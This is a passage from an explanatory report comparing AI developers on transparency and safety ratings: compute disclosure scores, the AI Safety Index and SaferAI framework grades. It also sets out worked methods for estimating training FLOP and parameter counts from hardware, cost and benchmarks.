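|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | 0 of 9 (0%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | Neither |
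| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | 0 of 9 (0%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | Neither |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 1 of 9 (11%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | Neither |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 2 of 9 (22%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | Both |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | 1 of 9 (11%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | Neither |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | Both |

(In places Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's total as 43 and Meta's as 28. Only 46 and 31 fit their average of 40.69.)

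Google and xAI each earned their only compute point by disclosing that they train on their own chips. Meta earned that point too, and another for reporting 1,999 tons of carbon emissions. It also reported 7.38 million GPU-hours of training on H100 chips, but earned no point for this because it didn't give the number of chips or how long training took in calendar time.

Anthropic did not earn even the point for disclosing its compute provider. It has announced partnerships with Google and Amazon but keeps confidential how it divides work between them, and the researchers could not tell which company's chips had trained Claude Opus 4. It gave the same reply for each of the other eight compute indicators, that the information was proprietary.

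### DeepSeek's score, indicator by indicator

DeepSeek earned more compute points than any other developer in the table without stating a FLOP figure. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* shows how the researchers treated this partial disclosure. The report covers both R1 and DeepSeek-V3 because DeepSeek made R1 by training the earlier V3 further.

DeepSeek had reported that its final training run used about 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The researchers awarded no point for this because DeepSeek had not stated the total in FLOP, though they noted that a reader could estimate it by assuming a conversion factor. DeepSeek also earned no point for compute that included experiments, because it had published nothing on it.

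DeepSeek did earn the point for duration, although the researchers had to calculate the total themselves. V3's pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek had reported that each trillion took 3.7 days, which gave them 55 days. They added about 12 days for the reinforcement learning behind R1, which had taken 198 hours in one phase and 80 in another, for a total of 67 days.

DeepSeek earned the hardware point because it had named 2,048 H800 chips for V3 and 512 for R1. For the provider, the researchers concluded that DeepSeek owned the machines because it refers to "our cluster" in one passage. DeepSeek had published nothing about energy, carbon or water, so it earned none of those three points.

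The last point, for internal compute allocation, was generous. Under the rule, developers should report the compute given to each team, and the sample answer lists shares for safety, pretraining, post-training and infrastructure. DeepSeek instead published GPU-hours for each stage of training: 2.664 million for V3's pretraining, 119,000 to extend the length of text it could handle, 5,000 for its post-training, and smaller amounts for R1. These figures leave out research experiments and safety work, so readers can learn little from them about compute allocation in Dean and Larsen's sense.

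The researchers were therefore willing to calculate duration but not FLOP. This distinction is reasonable, because converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires a guess about how much of the chips' capacity was used. But DeepSeek also earned points for its token count and configuration file, which let a reader apply the 6ND rule to pretraining without that guess. DeepSeek scored zero for FLOP because it didn't state the number, even though outsiders can work it out.

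### The largest models are the least documented

Wan and colleagues report that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclose the least about it. This comparison relies on Epoch AI's estimates because the developers haven't published the real figures, but the uncertainty hardly matters at the extremes. For example, IBM's final training run cost $2 million and produced a model with 8 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as GPT-3 had in 2020.

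The most important result in the index for anyone tracking the pace of AI is that the published FLOP totals come from small models far from the frontier. These totals would help Our World in Data very little in its aim of separating the effects of compute from those of know-how.

Commercial secrecy around expensive compute may explain part of the pattern, and so may the type of customer. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which have more reason than ordinary users to ask how a supplier built its model. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and earned only one compute point. Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that a company's own choices matter a great deal, since the market neither forces companies to disclose nor prevents them from doing so.

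### Whether the index changes what companies publish

When the index launched in 2023, its co-leader Rishi Bommasani hoped that showing AI developers how they compared with competitors would "motivate them to improve their transparency", according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

The best evidence that the index can get developers to disclose more comes from the year after its first edition. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators, but used reports that the companies wrote for it. Several companies disclosed the compute, in FLOP, and hardware used to train their flagship models for the first time. Across all topics, the average company published new information on 16.6 indicators. This information accounted for roughly half the points of AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Because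 it appeared in reports written for the index, it is hard to attribute the disclosures to anything else.

The effect didn't always last. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, along with figures for its corpus (1.2 trillion tokens), energy use (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours) and carbon emissions (2 to 300 tons). Under the 6ND rule, the compute and token count imply a model of about 83 billion parameters. In 2025, reporting on a newer model called Jamba 1.6, the company gave none of the four figures, and without a token count, outsiders can't work out the model's training compute. The company also stopped giving exact counts of Nvidia and Google chips, and wrote instead that it had used about 1,500 processors, some 60 percent of them from Nvidia.

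AI21 Labs lost little by this. The four missing figures correspond to four points out of 100, and it still finished third with 66.

Larger companies also disclosed less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Meta had disclosed that it used 16,000 A100 chips for its earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave only the chip type and total hours. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025.

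The index still led companies to disclose some new facts in 2025, where they had little to lose by doing so. An earlier review had found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about their promised measures to protect model weights from theft. In the 2025 edition, 8 of 13 companies described such measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, together earned 4 of the 45 compute points available to them, none for disclosing a FLOP total. All five still finished in the middle of the ranking, and much of their score came from areas such as usage policies. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to reach a high one. If so, the ranking puts almost no pressure on them to publish compute, because they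 can stay in the middle without doing so.

### How much the scores can bear

The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much companies changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, while 55 were new and 36 were revised, some of them to be stricter. The 2025 edition also added several companies that had not agreed to write reports, whereas the 2024 edition scored only those that had. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged under 22 points.

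Wan and colleagues acknowledge the problem, so they compare the nine companies they scored in both years. Seven of the nine scored lower in 2025. By their figures, the nine averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, and part of that drop must come from the stricter questions. The rise from 37 to 58 the year before is similarly weak evidence, because companies could for the first time add unpublished facts to their own reports. Better evidence than the averages comes from changes in a single company's answer to an unchanged question, such as the retreats by AI21 Labs and OpenAI.

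Equal weighting is a more serious drawback for anyone interested in compute. A FLOP total for the final training run is worth one point, the same as a change log or terms of use, which every company published. If OpenAI had satisfied all nine compute indicators, its score would have risen from 35 to 44, still below Anthropic, which satisfied none. The researchers publish the result for every indicator, so readers can look up compute directly, but journalists and company executives are more likely to notice the total score.

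The researchers check whether a company's written answer contains the required facts, but the procedure has no step for comparing a FLOP figure with the company's internal records. They define transparency as public access to information, so a wrong number could earn the same point as a right one. The requirement to explain the method helps somewhat, because outsiders can then check whether the total fits the stated hardware and training time.

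Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those whose reports the researchers wrote. This is partly because only a company can add unpublished facts, though companies that refuse to take part may also be more secretive. Who wrote the report probably made little difference to the compute scores of the leading companies. OpenAI wrote its own report and Anthropic commented on a draft of its report, and both scored zero on compute.

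The index's authors have ties to the industry. According to the paper, Kevin Klyman joined Google after the scores were final. Google received one point for compute and none for model information, which does not suggest favorable treatment. The Stanford institutes that house the index also have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer. The paper states that these relationships did not affect the results, and because IBM's answers are public, readers can check them against the criteria.

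The December 2025 edition is the latest listed on the project's website, and its scores describe the models that companies considered their flagships in May 2025. Wan and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They expect a 2026 edition to find more openness about training data, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of that data, but they make no such prediction for compute.

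## How the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI grade companies

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI grade companies on how well they manage the dangers of AI. Neither gives credit for publishing training compute or parameter counts. Anthropic comes first in both ratings, although it called its compute figures proprietary in its response to the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

### How the AI Safety Index works

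The Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index in December 2024 and has published three more editions since. For the latest, *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies. The institute's staff chose mainly companies with the most capable models, as ranked by the public leaderboard Arena, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

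The institute's staff collect facts on 37 topics, called indicators, which are grouped into six domains. The experts grade only the domains, whereas the transparency index scores each indicator.

| Domain | Indicators | Main topics | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
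| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- (Anthropic) |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Written policies for identifying, measuring, reducing and governing risk | B- (Anthropic) |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling very advanced AI | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | B (Anthropic) |
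| Information sharing | 10 | System prompts, rules for model behavior, pledges, incident reports, lobbying | B+ (Anthropic) |

Staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026. Most of it came from the companies' own publications, such as research papers, policies and the "system cards" that describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Staff also used benchmark results, news reports and other groups' research.

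To fill the gaps, they sent each company a survey of 34 questions. Sixteen concern whistleblowing, and the rest cover outside testing before release, internal use of models, and safety practices. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (a Chinese developer, formerly Zhipu AI) answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered before.

The panel received this evidence as a set of grading sheets. Its members include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who coauthored the standard AI textbook; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. Each member graded the domains that matched their expertise. The sheets define each letter grade but set no weights for the indicators, so when grading current harms, one reviewer could treat military work as decisive while another relied mainly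 on benchmark scores.

The institute then converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, an A- is 3.7, a B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains, so the four governance indicators together carry as much weight as the nine on current harms. It converts the final score back to a letter, apparently by rounding down. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7.

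### Grades since December 2024

The table shows each company's overall grade in all four editions. The July 2025 grades come from the second edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The December 2024 grades come from a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* article. That article gives exact grades only for Anthropic and Meta.

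| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C- | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D+ or lower | F | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | D | F | 0.65 |
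| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F | 0.33 |

The leading companies' grades are higher than in 2024 but have largely stopped rising. Anthropic's score rose by only 0.02 between July 2025 and July 2026. In the latest edition, four companies' grades fell, and only Meta's rose.

The reviewers complained in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic, for example, had replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this as the main news in the report.

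Small changes in grades between editions mean little, because the institute has changed both the indicators and the panel. In 2026 it added two indicators to the current-harms domain, one on military use and one on major safety incidents. xAI's grade in that domain fell to an F from a D+ a year earlier, and reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexualized images of minors. The new indicator on incidents may have contributed to the drop.

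### What the information-sharing grade rewards

If the index gave credit for publishing compute, it would most likely do so in the information sharing domain, which the Future of Life Institute defines as how openly companies share information about their products, risks and risk management. Only two of the domain's ten indicators concern technical facts about a model, and neither covers size or compute.

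One of the two is system-prompt transparency. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company gives a model before a user types anything. Anthropic has published the prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, although the programmer Simon Willison found that they leave out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. xAI put Grok's prompts online after two unauthorized changes to them in 2025. The other seven companies do not publish their system prompts.

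The second technical indicator is whether a company publishes a detailed specification of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, about 28,000 words long, specifies whose instructions a model should prioritize when they conflict. Anthropic's "constitution" sets out the values the company wants Claude to have.

Five indicators each record whether a company has joined a particular initiative: the G7's voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, the institute's own survey, and a public statement from October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence. The table covers the two technical indicators and three of these five.

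| Company | System prompts | Behavior specification | G7 report | EU code | Survey | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed | Yes | B+ |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Signed | Yes | B- |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | Yes | Signed | Yes | B- |
| Meta | No | Promised | No | Declined | Yes | D+ |
| xAI | Some | No | No | One chapter | No | D |
| Z.ai | No | No | No | No stance | Yes | D |
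| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | No stance | No | D |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No stance | No | D- |
| Mistral | No | No | No | Signed | No | D- |

(The three Chinese companies are based outside the G7.)

The remaining indicators cover incidents, warnings and politics. The institute checks whether companies commit to telling governments about serious incidents. Anthropic has a written procedure for reporting to the authorities under Californian and European law. OpenAI said in the survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, though it regularly publishes reports on people who misuse its models.

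Another indicator tracks how openly a company's leaders talk about catastrophic risk. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25 percent, whereas Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, often dismisses such warnings as a distraction tactic. The last indicator covers lobbying. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois bill on the safety of frontier AI, while a trade association whose members include Google and Meta opposed it.

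A company's grade for information sharing depends partly on its political positions. To earn an A, it should make "detailed, verifiable disclosures on model safety and governance", cooperate fully with outside evaluators, and argue publicly for stronger standards. It could do all of this without disclosing the size of any of its models.

The grade is also hard to trace to the evidence. xAI publishes some system prompts and Google DeepMind publishes none, yet xAI received a D and Google DeepMind a B-. Google DeepMind did file a G7 report, sign the whole EU code and answer the survey. But the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much each counted.

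The higher grades in this domain fell between July 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic went from an A- to a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from a B to a B-, and xAI from a C+ to a D. Meta and DeepSeek improved slightly from very low grades.

### How SaferAI scores safety frameworks

SaferAI rates only safety frameworks, the policies in which companies set out how they will identify and respond to catastrophic risks from their models. Many developers promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve that had done so. Mistral and Zhipu AI had promised a framework but not published one, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had done neither, so none of the four has a score.

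The researchers used 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each making up a quarter of the total.

Risk identification covers whether a company classifies known risks, searches for new ones, and works out step by step how each could lead to harm. Under risk analysis and evaluation, the company should state the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths from biological weapons or an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks. It should then set thresholds in pairs. In a hypothetical pair, if a model can guide a beginner through most of the steps to make a pathogen, the company must show that its filters block nearly all such requests.

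Risk treatment covers protections such as security against model theft and safeguards against misuse. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them, and what the company tells outsiders about how it manages risk.

SaferAI gives a company's framework a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. Zero means the company doesn't mention the subject, 50 means it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 means its approach is exemplary. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". More important criteria carry more weight. Some criteria can be met in different ways, and SaferAI counts whichever scores higher. For example, a company that doesn't test its models rigorously itself can still earn full marks by having outsiders do it.

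Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency. They published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

The table shows five prominent companies. The July 2025 column comes from SaferAI's previous edition, and the other figures are from December 2025.

| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, December 2025 | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
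|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |

Anthropic's total is the average of its scores on four dimensions: (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25, or 34 percent. Anthropic did best on governance partly because it was the only company to describe in detail a senior officer responsible for risk. The median company scored 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8 percent.

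These scores are low because SaferAI deliberately compares a young industry with much older ones. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. The companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting commitments that their competitors have already made.

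Scores changed very little between July and December 2025. xAI's two-point drop may be connected to its final framework, from August 2025, which left out specific capability thresholds that were in the draft.

SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024, are harder to compare. *TIME* reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that SaferAI scored companies from 0 to 5 and gave xAI a 0. Anthropic led the six companies, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a "weak" rating. By July 2025 OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind, but SaferAI had also stopped counting research papers and system cards. That change hurt companies that published good safety research but made few firm promises. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, attributed Google's low score to its lack of such promises.

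SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The December 2025 scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 framework, which weakened the company's pledge to pause.

### Whether publishing compute can raise a grade

None of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index covers training compute or parameter counts. The reviewers choose their own weights, so one could mark a company down for secrecy about compute. The institute's summary of their comments on information sharing covers system prompts, lobbying and company leaders' statements, but does not mention compute.

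SaferAI's grading puts little pressure on companies to publish compute figures, mainly because SaferAI doesn't read the technical reports or system cards where companies normally publish them. Its transparency criteria are about how a company manages risk.

Compute can still affect a company's grade indirectly, as a trigger for safety testing. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that SaferAI scored, called for a full new assessment once a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold since the last one. (Effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as extra computation.) SaferAI gives credit for monitoring risk throughout a model's life, so a rule like this could raise a company's score. Anthropic has to know its compute to apply the rule, but it doesn't have to disclose it.

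The safety grades and the disclosure scores overlap little, as Anthropic's results show. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, based on evidence such as its system prompts, its constitution, its G7 report and its support for state safety laws. SaferAI gave it 34 percent, based on how detailed Anthropic's written commitments are. None of this evidence would help an outsider work out how much compute went into Claude, and Anthropic scored zero out of nine on compute in the transparency index.

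If Anthropic published the total FLOP for its newest model and explained how it counted them, it would gain a point in the transparency index, provided it had met the rest of the requirement. Its score from SaferAI would stay the same, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers would have no indicator for the figure.

DeepSeek shows that a company can be open about how it built a model while publishing very little about how it would prevent a disaster. It earned four of the nine compute points, more than any other leading developer, but it has an F for safety and no framework for SaferAI to score.

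The Future of Life Institute collects expert opinion on a company's overall conduct, including its products' record and its politics. SaferAI measures how specific and firm a company's written promises are, and the transparency index records whether particular facts are public. A high safety grade is therefore no evidence that a company is open about scale, and it is almost useless for measuring the pace of AI progress.

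### Criticisms and the raters' replies

Letter grades make the AI Safety Index look more precise than it is. If all seven experts had graded a domain and one had graded OpenAI a full letter higher in that domain, its overall score would have risen by about 0.02, enough to turn its C into a C+. The report gives OpenAI a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text. The broad groupings of companies are more reliable, since no single reviewer could close the gap between Anthropic at 2.66 and Mistral at 0.33.

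The institute acknowledges that letting experts use their own judgment can make grades less consistent. It responds that its panelists have relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, and that they use written grading scales to hold every company to the same standard. SaferAI also relies on judgment, and Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree over whether an answer deserves 25 or 50 percent. They publish their reasoning, so critics can challenge individual scores, which isn't possible with the institute's confidential grades.

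Both raters also depend on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it can't assess, for example, how well companies protect their model weights from theft. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

SaferAI could give a high grade to a company that writes a good policy and then ignores it. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a system card. A company could also earn credit for a threshold that is far too lenient, because the criteria test whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good. Some companies may do better in private than their frameworks show, but Stelling and colleagues argue that companies ought to document these practices publicly, so a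 low score is still a fair judgment of the framework.

The survey creates a different problem, because a company that declines to answer gives the reviewers less evidence and also loses credit, since answering is one of the indicators. The five companies that answered are also the five highest-ranked. The effect is probably modest, because Z.ai answered, Alibaba Cloud did not, and they finished 0.01 apart. Participation has grown since the early editions. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced for the institute that five leading companies had taken part for the first time that December.

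The Future of Life Institute also campaigns, and its home page lists the index beside projects such as "The Pro-Human AI Declaration". Companies get credit for endorsing the institute's own superintelligence statement. The institute has called for a pause, and it uses the index to recommend that Anthropic and Google DeepMind restore their pledges to pause.

The main safeguard is that outside experts award the grades, though the institute picks both the experts and the indicators. The results don't suggest that agreeing with the institute leads to a good grade. Z.ai's chief executive was the only head of a graded company to sign the superintelligence statement, but Z.ai got a D for information sharing. When the first edition came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said its purpose was "not to shame anybody".

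SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, because it helped the Abu Dhabi company G42 write its framework and then ranked G42 third of twelve, with 24 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, and readers can check G42's scores against the published reasoning. The two ratings are also not fully independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety-frameworks domain, though its own panel sets the grades.

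The companies' published replies are mostly survey answers. OpenAI objected to the wording of a question about which forms of retaliation its whistleblowing policy bans, and argued that the law already treats dismissal and demotion as retaliation. Meta said that staff can read its full whistleblower policy and that its public code of conduct summarizes it. Z.ai and Alibaba have publicly denied American allegations of ties to the Chinese military, which the institute recorded under current harms.

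The institute's published method includes no step for companies to contest a draft grade. Companies that contested drafts of the transparency index often raised their scores, so some safety grades may rest on mistakes that a company could have pointed out.

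## How outsiders estimate the numbers that are not published

Outsiders estimate a model's training compute from related facts they can find. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how the organization fills in its database, the source of most public figures. If a developer has published a total, Epoch AI uses it. Otherwise it chooses among four methods, depending on which facts are available.

| Method | Facts needed | Calculation |
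|---|---|---|
| Operation counting | Active parameters and training tokens | 6 × parameters × tokens |
| Hardware | Chip type, number of chips, training time, number format | Chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization |
| Cost | Spending on the final training run | Spending ÷ price per chip-hour, then as for hardware |
| Benchmarks | Test scores | Compute of models with similar scores |

### Counting operations and counting chips

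Operation counting applies the 6ND rule from the first section. The token count has to include repeats, so three passes over a collection of two trillion tokens count as six trillion. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the inputs, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization.

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI puts it at around 30 to 50 percent for large runs. A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format the run uses.

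Epoch AI's example is iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's 2020 image model ImageGPT. OpenAI had written only that the model trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip). Epoch AI assumed that training used 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is 125 trillion operations per second, and that the chips ran at 30 percent of that peak. This gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, while assuming 50 percent would have given 1.35 × 10^22.

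### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

DeepSeek published enough about V3 for anyone to use both methods and compare the answers. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

For the hardware method, DeepSeek's H800 chips spent about 180,000 chip-hours on each trillion tokens, or 2.66 million on all of pretraining. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with export rules. Its peak speed for 16-bit numbers is the same as the H100's, 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s). At full speed, the chips could have performed:

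(2.66 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) = 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing the first total by the second gives a utilization of about 35 percent. An outsider who knew only the chips and the hours, and assumed a utilization of 30 to 50 percent, would have estimated between 2.8 × 10^24 and 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a range that includes the correct figure.

DeepSeek's engineers later reported in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) that training took about 250 billion operations per token. The 6ND rule gives a lower figure, 222 billion, mainly because it ignores attention. With the higher figure, the total is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and utilization is 39 percent, which matches the 38.94 percent they measured. They also report 43.73 percent under a looser convention that counts attention from each token to later ones, which the model doesn't use. These differences are far smaller than the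 errors in most public estimates.

Three mistakes would cause larger errors. The first is using the total parameter count, which gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times too high. Anyone with the hardware figures would notice, because the chips could have done less than a sixth of that work even at full speed. Without those figures, a reader might conclude that V3 took more compute than Llama 3 405B, when Llama in fact took over ten times as much.

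Another mistake is to apply a typical utilization to the wrong peak speed. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. Assuming 30 to 50 percent of that peak gives 5.7 × 10^24 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, up to nearly three times the counted total. It is valid to use the 8-bit peak, but V3's utilization measured against it is only about 17 percent. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives 23 percent, because it used the 8-bit peak and also assumed a slower version of the chip than the one DeepSeek's engineers describe. Neither choice affected its compute estimate of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which came from counting operations.

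Finally, the chip's datasheet is easy to misread. NVIDIA lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 TFLOP/s, with an asterisk. According to a footnote in another version of the sheet (NVIDIA, 2024), the starred figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut for skipping multiplications by zero, and are half as high without it. Missing the asterisk would double the estimate.

### Reinforcement learning is harder to count

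DeepSeek disclosed much less about the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. Epoch AI estimated that the main phase took 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question, at an average of about 4,000 tokens per answer. That comes to roughly two trillion tokens. Epoch assumed eight operations per active parameter per token instead of six, because V3's attention takes unusually many operations when the model generates text. Its estimate for the total was 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under a fifth of the compute used for pretraining.

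The numbers of questions and answers came from DeepSeek's earlier work, because the R1 paper didn't state them. If DeepSeek used 512 questions per step, which Epoch AI considered quite plausible, the true figure was half the estimate. An error of this size hardly changes R1's total, but it would matter much more for a model whose developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

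### Working back from spending

Sometimes the only clue is a sum of money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used a formula to convert compute into dollars. Turned around, it converts dollars into compute:

C = (spending ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Outsiders assumed that H800 chips cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and run at 15 to 35 percent utilization during pretraining. Epoch AI put the cost of pretraining DeepSeek-V3 at $5.3 million, assuming $2 an hour. Someone who knew only that cost and used the extremes of both ranges would estimate between 0.9 × 10^24 and 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. This range includes the correct total, but its top is almost five times its bottom, even though the spending is fixed.

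Treating a company's whole research budget for compute as the cost of its final training runs produces a larger error. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese developers, over slightly different periods. Using the whole budget would therefore overestimate the cost of these companies' final runs by a factor of between four and ten.

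### Working back from test scores

When Epoch AI knows little about a model's size, data or hardware, it can estimate the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It collects results for many models whose compute is known, such as the Llama 3 family. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates score to training compute, then reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score. To check the curves, it leaves out some of the results and tests whether the estimates are still reliable. It also considers anything known about the developer's computing resources.

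This method assumes that the unknown model's developer was about as efficient as the developers of the comparison models. Epoch AI compared leading models from 2024 only with models at least roughly as efficient as Llama 3. If a developer can get the same scores with a sixth of the compute, the estimate will be six times too high.

These estimates can't be used to separate the effect of compute from that of know-how, because they are based on an assumption about how compute relates to test scores. Epoch AI tells researchers to leave them out of any study of that relationship, and labels them in its database so that researchers can identify them.

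### What the confidence grades mean

Epoch AI gives each record one of three grades, and intends the true value to fall within the stated range 90 percent of the time.

| Grade | Range | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | A technical paper that gives the number of chips and the training time |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | A detailed leak, an engineer's remark on a podcast, the size of a data center |
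| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | The compute of other models with similar abilities |

An estimate can get the top grade even if utilization is guessed, because utilization usually falls within a narrow range, 30 to 50 percent. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is in the bottom grade because it relies on secondhand reports that gave only a rough idea of the hardware and training time.

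For a central estimate of 10^25 FLOP, the speculative range runs from 3.2 × 10^23, about the compute used to train GPT-3, to 3.1 × 10^26, three times the common legal threshold. One model in ten should fall outside this range. Epoch AI's *AI models*, the public version of the database, marks speculative estimates with a small question mark on its graph.

Each record has a single grade that covers compute, parameters and dataset size, and the least certain of the three sets it. A model with a well-documented parameter count can therefore be graded "speculative" because of its compute, or vice versa.

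### Guessing parameters from price and speed

Researchers also estimate parameter counts that companies don't publish. They usually work from how fast a company's service produces text and how much it charges. On the same hardware, a larger model is slower and more expensive to run because, for each token, the chips perform about two operations per active parameter and also have to fetch parameters from memory.

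Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, applied this reasoning to the leading models of the time.

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Parameters, by Erdil's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 | 1.8 trillion |
| GPT-4 Turbo | At most about 55 | $30 | – |
| GPT-4o | 100–150 | $10 | About 200 billion |
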